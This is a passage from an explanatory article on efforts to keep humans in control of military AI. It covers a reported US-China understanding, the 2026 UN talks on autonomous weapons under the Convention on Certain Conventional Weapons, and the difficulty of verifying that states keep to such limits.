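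The only evidence for this understanding so far is one official's description of a conversation. The two presidents' written statements don't mention it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi only as wanting AI to remain under human control, without reference to the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

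### The UN talks

More than a hundred countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026, Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that resistance from the US and Russia had put even the expert group's text in doubt. The group still agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether they would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

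A review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with those elements. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. On November 21 the conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Activists also blamed the United States, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

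Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Committee appealed to governments to act on an October UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

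Such a treaty would regulate individual weapons but would not create a way to halt two armies at once. It could still reduce the need for such a halt by requiring a person to approve each attack, which would slow any exchange of fire.

Supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, where no single country has a veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined that treaty. A similar ban on autonomous weapons might discourage smaller armies from buying them, but it would not bind the powers whose machines are most likely to confront each other at high speed.

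### Whether anyone could verify restraint

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law cites the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for its circuit-breaker treaty. But chemical inspectors look for factories and stockpiles, while a weapon's autonomy may be a software setting. Scharre notes that American warships have long had missile defences with an automatic mode that the crew can switch on. An inspector who found that mode off could not tell whether the crew would switch it on later. Sceptics of a treaty can fairly argue that the more honest side would keep to the limits while its rival secretly ignored them.

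This objection is strongest when each side gains by cheating, as in the first version of the halt-or-continue table. Each side would then break an unverified promise and expect the other to do the same. But when striking a halted rival leads to an unwanted war, a promise can help without inspections. It only has to make each side somewhat more confident that the other will halt, say from 60 to 70 percent, which passes the 67 percent threshold in the example. Agreements without inspections are therefore more likely to work for peacetime accidents than for a war that one side has already chosen.

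Supporters of a treaty can also point to the convention's ban on blinding lasers, which armies have mostly kept to even though it has no inspection system. But armies may never have wanted those weapons very much, and they clearly want autonomous ones.

Governments could avoid part of the problem by limiting conduct, as the navies did in 1972, instead of software. A captain can see how close a drone boat has come and detect whether its radar has locked on, but can't tell whether it needs a person's permission to fire. After an incident, each side could also hand over a sealed record of what its machines detected and did. A government could fake its record, but the fake would have to match what the other side's sensors had picked up.
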